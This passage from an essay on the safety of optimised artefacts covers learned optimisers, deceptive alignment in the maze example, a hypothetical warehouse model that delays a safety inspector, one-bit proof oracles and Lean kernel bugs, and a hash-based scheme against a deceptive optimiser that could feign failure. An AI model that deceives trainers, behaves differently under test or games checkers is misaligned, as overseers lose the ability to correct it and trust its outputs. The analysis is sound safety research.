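Narrow scope creates its own risk. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works as promised, he publishes it, and the world gets clean power. But he never thought to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and the model's answer would have been yes. Soon anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home, and nobody can withdraw the published plans.

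Nothing in this story selects for weapons, and no machine deceives anybody. Wentworth concludes that a tool is safe only if its user knows what to ask, which is a poor safeguard when the tool is valuable because it handles problems too complicated for its users. He compares such a user to a two-year-old playing on a table saw. Some modern table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and he would like AI designers to build in similar protection. Designers would then have to ask the right questions once, instead of every user having to ask them every time.

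A critic replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that accident rates have fallen over time because people learn how accidents happen. That is a reasonable hope for accidents small enough to learn from, but people could not undo the one in Wentworth's example. Another reader called the story a case of misuse, because somebody still has to build the bomb. It is misuse, but this doesn't help the argument for simulator-bound search, because the design puts the bomb within everyone's reach and the design process did not account for this.

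One of the comments adds a selection effect. Suppose 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while 1% would miss it and publish. A language model that imitates published text will then write like the 1% when asked for the design. Because its training data lacks the warnings, its answer would be more careless than what the average inventor would write.

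Refrigerants are a real example. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, went through the chemical elements looking for a compound that would boil at a suitable temperature without being poisonous or flammable. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), which met all these requirements. It was also so stable that it drifted intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light broke it apart and released chlorine. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

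Midgley's group had no simulator, but they compared candidates on a short list of properties that did not include effects on the upper atmosphere. The one-in-a-million calculation for the misleading antenna assumed that the harmful property was unrelated to the score, but with CFCs the two were closely related. A compound that hardly reacts with anything will not burn or poison people, and it will also last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Selecting for safety in the kitchen therefore made harm to the ozone layer more likely than choosing a chemical at random would have.

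Adding the missing effects one by one is slow. In the discussion of *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a critic considers an AI whose goal for a fusion reactor includes a limit on radiation, and asks whether the goal also covers toxic chemicals, waste heat, and interference from the electromagnets with nearby electronics. The reply is to give the AI smaller tasks, such as building one auxiliary subsystem from a fixed set of parts, and to have people check each result. Smaller tasks leave fewer ways to cause harm, but even a component as small as a refrigerator's refrigerant can cause it.

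Widening the scope instead has the drawback shown in the painkiller example. A simulator that includes the public can reveal the risk of a home-made bomb, but a search can also use it to find ways to influence the public. This is less of a problem for additions such as ozone chemistry, which don't involve people. Engineers can therefore add a great deal of physics, chemistry and biology before a search gains any ability to steer people. The difficult cases are harms that depend on what people will do, such as the bomb, because a simulator has to represent people to predict their actions.

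### What the artefact does after the search

An omitted effect matters more when the artefact can do more at runtime. Simulator-bound searches can produce very different things:

| Artefact | What it does at runtime | What determines its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, such as an antenna | Responds to forces and fields | Physics and the people who use it |
| Controller, such as a robot's gait | Turns sensor readings into movements | A fixed rule, applied to new readings |
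| Program, such as a scheduling rule | Processes each new input | Its code, inputs and permissions |
| Plan addressed to people | Nothing until people act on it | The people who follow, change or drop it |
| Learned model that searches | Compares options and acts on the best | Its own model of the world and its own objective |

The effects of a fixed shape are the easiest to foresee because it cannot react differently to different people. A controller chooses among movements, so its effects depend on sensor readings that may never have occurred in the simulator. A program can be as limited as a controller or far more powerful, depending on what its operators connect it to, and they can copy it to thousands of machines in a minute. A plan seems the safest of the five because people have to act on each step before it has an effect.

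But a plan for a complicated task is often too long to write down. Soares gives the example of chess, where a program cannot list its moves at the start of a game because each one depends on the opponent's replies. If the opponent has only three sensible replies at each turn, a complete list for a 30-move game has to cover about 200 trillion lines of play. Commenters discussed whether a beginner could get round this with a very clever book that steered the champion Magnus Carlsen into predictable replies. One of them looked up how often Carlsen and other players had chosen the expected reply at each step of a well-known opening. After six moves, the chance that the game was still following the book was about 20%.

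Soares concludes that a system asked for a plan in a domain like this will do one of four things: find no plan, run out of time and memory, propose a plan that includes running a reasoning program while events unfold, or ask for new observations and recommend only the next step. If the plan includes a reasoning program, people need to make that program safe. If the system recommends one step at a time, it is a controller that acts through people, even if they call it an oracle. Soares doesn't think every useful task is like this, and suggests that a lot of fast trial and error might find a cure for cancer.

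### When the artefact is itself an optimiser

A search can also produce an optimiser without anyone asking for one. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues analysed this possibility in the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which he discussed in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. They call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans and chooses among them by some objective. Hubinger expects training to produce such models in some cases, because search is a fairly simple procedure that works in many situations.

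There are then two searches, one after the other:

during the design: a∗ = argmax over a ∈ A of U(S(a))

at runtime: m∗ = argmax over m ∈ M of V(T(o, m))

The artefact a∗ receives an observation o, uses its own model T to predict the result of each action m in the set M, and takes the action that ranks highest under its own objective V. Engineers chose U and S, but V and T took whatever form happened to score well in the simulator.

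Hubinger illustrates the difference between U and V with mazes. Suppose engineers train a model on small mazes and reward it for reaching the end, where there is always a green arrow. The model may have learned to go to the end of the maze or to go to the arrow. Its behaviour in training is identical either way, so the engineers can't tell which objective it has, however often they score it on those mazes. Then they put it in larger mazes with the arrow in the middle. If it is pursuing the arrow, it will use its maze-solving skill to get there instead of to the end.

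This failure is different from a robot falling over because its simulator was inaccurate. The reality gap usually makes an artefact less competent, which limits what it can achieve. The model in the maze stays competent, but at something nobody wanted. Better physics in the simulator would not help, because the simulated mazes were accurate.

Separating design from runtime protects people least in this case, because the separation applies only to the first search. Suppose a company trains a model to manage a warehouse in a simulator of shelves, orders and conveyor belts. The training runs on an isolated computer and affects nothing outside it. But the company started from a general language model, so T includes much that S left out. At runtime the model reads the company's email and infers that delaying its reply to a safety inspector will keep the conveyor belts moving for longer. The simulator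 had no inspectors, so training neither rewarded nor penalised this tactic.

The engineers inspected and approved the model as a single artefact, but it will go on making choices when it runs. None of the four premises that made the original search look safe holds for the running model. It affects the world while it is still searching, and it takes real events into account when it compares actions. It produces thousands of outputs, most of which nobody inspects before they take effect. Its predictions may also differ from the simulator's.

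Hubinger describes a worse possibility, which he calls deceptive alignment. A model that wants to reach the green arrow might realise that it is in training and that its trainers will modify it unless it goes to the end of the maze. It would then go to the end during training and pursue the arrow afterwards. To do this, the model has to know a good deal about its own situation, which rules out the ST5 program and probably a small robot controller. If a model has that knowledge, a simulator may make deception easier, because every visible difference between the simulator and the world is a clue to which one it is in.

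Continuing to train the model after release reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. As Hubinger points out, the model acts in each new situation before anyone can correct it, so the correction comes too late if the mistake is irreversible.

An artefact that searches at runtime is not necessarily dangerous. A chess engine searches on every move, and a factory arm may compare thousands of gripper paths before moving. The warehouse model's kind of trick can't arise in either, because their internal models contain only a board or a set of joints. Programmers wrote those models and can read them to see what they cover. Nobody wrote the internal model of a large neural network, and in 2021 Hubinger agreed with Filan's remark that researchers could say very little about how such networks work inside.

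## How far does narrowing or checking the output limit its effects?

Premise 3 of the safety argument is that only the artefact passes from the search into the world, and that people can inspect it first. People can strengthen this premise by limiting the search to a smaller output or by checking the output more strictly. An output's size is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what the output can do.

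### Counting the bits

We can treat an artefact as a message from the search to the world. If A is the set of possible outputs and |A| is how many there are, choosing one of them conveys at most

log₂ |A|

bits. An antenna described by 20 numbers, each with 1,024 possible values, takes 10 bits per number, or 200 bits in all. That allows about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ different antennas. A program of four kilobytes is a message of about 32,000 bits, and an answer of yes or no is a message of one bit.

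A count of the output's bits has to include everything the receiver could notice. A system that can answer yes, answer no or stay silent has three options, which is about 1.6 bits. If it can answer at any of 1,024 seconds, its timing adds another 10 bits, so people who want a one-bit answer have to release it at a fixed time. The bits also add up over repeated questions, and 8,000 yes-or-no answers amount to a kilobyte.

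Narrowing the output limits how finely a search can choose among outcomes, but not how large the outcomes are. A ten-character web address drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits carries about 52 bits, roughly a quarter of the antenna's 200. But a computer that downloads and runs whatever it finds at that address may receive a program of several gigabytes, while the antenna's bits only specify how to bend a wire. Even a single bit can matter a great deal if a government uses it to choose between two policies.

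A small enough output can't cause harms that depend on many details the receiver doesn't already have. One bit, for example, can't contain the design of a new virus.

### A prover that returns one bit

The strongest case for a narrow output comes from an imagined argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob. She restricts the AI further each time he objects. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob worries about radio waves from its transistors. She runs it inside three layers of simulation, and he points out that it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. She limits each answer to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and he replies that if the AI has the wrong goals, she can't trust even its choice between two policies.

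Alice finally settles on a machine called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a standard set of axioms for mathematics. It works in four steps:

1. People write down a theorem T in advance.
2. The AI searches for a proof and passes it to a verifier, a small program that checks every step.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. People destroy the verifier with thermite, so that nothing except the bit gets out.

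Bob agrees that this might work. If the verifier is sound, an output of 1 guarantees that T follows from the axioms, whatever the AI's goals and however cunning it is. An output of 0 could mean that T has no proof, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. The AI can therefore influence people only by choosing which provable theorems to confirm.

The answer about the two policies was also a single bit, yet Bob was right to distrust it. The provability oracle is safer because people can check its answer with a program they understand.

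### What the guarantee rests on

The verifier outputs one bit, but it may have to read an enormous proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematical problem on Ngo's list of tasks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's length at about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof.

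A kernel can have bugs, and a proof can exploit them just as a candidate design can exploit an evaluator's. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one kind of expression. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but the expression exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the fault in Lean's kernel to make it accept any theorem.

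The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report, but other faults followed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem, whose real proof is very long. The notes for another Lean release list several more kernel faults. Some of these affect even the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, unless people also run an outside checker.

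Running a second kernel helps, but less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one in a million false proofs, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a trillion. But an optimiser doesn't submit false proofs at random, and it may search for one that both kernels accept. Kernels can also share faults. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmers had copied that part of the design. Even so, the false disproof needed two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

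The checks on the Riemann proof were much stricter. Rubinstein replayed all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel and confirmed that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, since an added assumption could let a false result pass. Nanoda then checked the 1.48 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the announcement, and six kernels accepted it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on the original have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Those who ran them also used an inert copy, with no program code that could interfere with the checking. As *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out, no human could take in the full proof,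 so machine checking is the closest thing to confirmation available for now.

Even a kernel with no bugs can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Under the new definition this is true, so the kernel is right to accept it, and Lean's other standard checks pass it too. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the proof. For the Riemann result, Rubinstein set out the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

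The choice of question is harder to secure. Bob complains that the finished oracle is useless because researchers rarely know in advance which theorem they need. When Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems, he answers that this would give it back a wide channel for influencing what people build. His complaint is too strong for ordinary mathematics, where confirming a known conjecture is valuable. But mathematicians usually want to see the proof too, rather than destroy it and keep only the one-bit result. Alpöge published all 17 million lines, and within two days Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to help people study the argument, with AI models as co-writers.

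### Proofs about programs

An engineer who wants a program can't keep only the bit either. The program has to leave the search, and a proof can guarantee only some property of it. Material on Lean's website (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, into Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem is short:

decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data, if the data is no larger than the limit

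The theorem covers every possible input, which no amount of testing could do. But it doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, since it would also hold for two programs that simply copied the data. It also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced.

A programmer explored that kind of gap by fuzzing a verified version of zlib (running it on huge numbers of strange inputs). kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on. A 2026 post of the same name on jmason.ie quotes the overall result that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code, and that both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. That is strong evidence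 for formal checking within its limits, but it also shows that attackers, or an optimiser, will have most success just outside what is checked.

The specification can be wrong as well as incomplete. Symbolic Software (2026), one side in a dispute over a supposedly verified encryption library, reported an error in the mathematical description that the code was meant to match. The error had been there since the first version in August 2024. According to Symbolic Software, the project's settings made the checker accept the relevant proof without examining it, so nobody noticed that the code and the description disagreed, while a status page listed that component as verified. People made these mistakes and could make them again when checking code written by a machine.

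Requiring a proof also leaves the proposer free to choose among all the programs that satisfy the theorem. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ four-kilobyte programs satisfies it, the choice among the programs that do still carries about 31,000 bits. A language model with a harmful bias could pick one with a hidden back door, as long as the program still satisfies the theorem.

### Letting chance narrow the choice

One published scheme is designed to remove that freedom without requiring people to recognise a back door. It assumes that the optimiser is untrustworthy and that people have a test for whether an output is good enough for the stated task. Before the optimiser answers, people randomly choose a hash function, which assigns every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1. They accept an output only if it passes the test and its number is 0. Each output that passes the test therefore has a 1/m chance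 of being accepted, and the optimiser cannot influence which ones are.

If S is the set of acceptable outputs and D is the set of dangerous ones within it, then on average

|S|/m acceptable outputs remain, of which |D|/m are dangerous

If there are 2⁴⁰ acceptable outputs and 2¹⁰ dangerous ones, and m = 2²⁵ (about 34 million), then about 2¹⁵, or 32,768, acceptable outputs remain. The expected number of dangerous outputs remaining is 2⁻¹⁵, so the chance that any remain is at most 1 in 32,768. The chance that no acceptable output remains is also below 1 in 32,768.

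The optimiser began with a free choice among 2⁴⁰ outputs, which is 40 bits. It needed only 30 bits to pick out the dangerous group, because that group makes up one in 2³⁰ outputs. The random rule leaves it with about 15 bits. But the rule also makes the search much harder, since the optimiser has to find something 34 million times rarer than before.

Choosing m is difficult because nobody knows the size of either set. If there were only 2²⁰ acceptable outputs, the same rule would probably exclude them all. People would then be tempted to lower m and ask again. A deceptive optimiser could exploit this by claiming to find nothing until m was low enough. At m = 2⁸, for example, about four of the 2¹⁰ dangerous outputs would remain, and the optimiser could return one of them. The scheme's inventor suggests comparing the answers of several different optimisers, which works unless they all deceive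 people in the same way.

A more basic objection is that dangerous outputs may not be rare. A critic imagines asking for a plan to cure cancer. The plan uses rented computers and databases, and nothing in it is malicious, but it never mentions changing a database's default password. Strangers find the database and copy the AI, which was stored there as a backup. The system knew about this common mistake, but fixing it had nothing to do with curing cancer. Most such plans would omit some precaution. If half of the 2⁴⁰ acceptable plans are unsafe, then so are about half of the 32,768 that remain, because random selection leaves the proportion unchanged.

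The inventor replied that the scheme is meant only for goals where most acceptable plans involve no dangerous steps, and that every method of this type has the same limit. For those goals, it removes the intelligent adversary and leaves only accidents and human attackers, which are easier to guard against. In the cancer example, people could keep the AI on a separate computer with no internet connection. The critic answered that people had been expected to keep language models off the internet too, but had connected them anyway.

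The critic also argued that a single bit of free choice could do a lot of harm, for example in a choice between two respectable databases, only one of which had an insecure default. Another commenter objected that this assumes the optimiser can choose *which* bit to control, whereas under the scheme it would choose between two randomly picked plans. The inventor agreed. The correction is fair, but it helps less when unsafe plans are common. If half of all plans are unsafe, a random choice is unsafe half the time, but an optimiser that prefers unsafe plans finds one among two random plans 75% of the time, and among ten 99.9% of the time.

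The scheme therefore suits a language model that might insert a rare back door into a compression program. It would not have helped with chlorofluorocarbons, because the stability that made them acceptable also caused their harm.

### What each kind of check can find

A search might produce the control program for an insulin pump. A formal proof could establish that the program never orders more than a stated dose in an hour, whatever the sensor reports. A doctor reading the specification might see that this dose would kill a small child, but the proof could not reveal that because the program stays within its limit. Neither check would reveal that the sensor gives false readings when the patient lies on it, because finding that fault requires someone to wear the pump in bed.

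Expert review works best when the argument for an output is short. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a mapping built from polynomials can be reversed. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the formula fits in a single social media post. Finding it was very hard, but a mathematician can check it without understanding how Claude found it, by confirming that a certain quantity is a nonzero constant and that the mapping sends two different points to the same place. Several independent mathematicians have verified the formula, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

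Long arguments are harder to check. Respected mathematicians have published proofs of the same conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the proof as a whole, and Hales turned to computer checking. The referees were experts with a precise question and plenty of time. An engineer approving thousands of lines of machine-written code before a deadline has neither a precise question nor plenty of time, so their approval is weak evidence that the code is safe.

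A reviewer can notice a danger that nobody thought to specify, as the engineer would have with the sharp bracket on the bicycle frame. Reviewers are most likely to do this when the artefact is simple enough to picture in use. Engineers can make such dangers easier to notice by restricting the search to simple designs, or by requiring a short explanation that someone can check independently of the design. An explanation written only to persuade the reviewer would make them harder to notice.

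### Testing in stages

Physical tests can expose faults that nobody anticipated. In the RoboBuilder experiments, the first 15 robots all passed in the simulator, then failed on real obstacles. But a test covers only the conditions and length of time it includes. If n independent trials produce no failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 successes, the rate could still be 1 in 100, and 300 trials have only a 3% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

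Staged testing limits the damage done before people discover a fault. Suppose one pump in 50 fails in its first month. A company that sells 10,000 at once will have about 200 failures. If it first tries ten pumps, it has an 18% chance of seeing a failure, and trying another hundred raises that chance to 89%. It can then stop after perhaps two or three failures. It can also give the first pumps to volunteers in a hospital, where a nurse would notice a failure.

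Staged release only works if harm appears quickly and grows with the number of copies in use. Midgley's refrigerants could have passed a decade of tests in kitchens, because the ozone loss depended on worldwide production and happened in the stratosphere. Staging also fails for an artefact that copies itself, since the first test may release as many copies as a full launch. Publishing the plans for a home fusion generator would have the same effect.

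Every physical test also lets the output affect the world. The ST5 antenna could do little harm in an anechoic chamber, but a new drug can injure the first person who takes it, and a robot can hit someone nearby. If engineers feed the results into another search, the series as a whole may begin to steer the world even though each search is isolated. When the artefact is a learned model, the test also gives it information. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test conditions without understanding anything, and a model that can recognise a test could change its behaviour deliberately.
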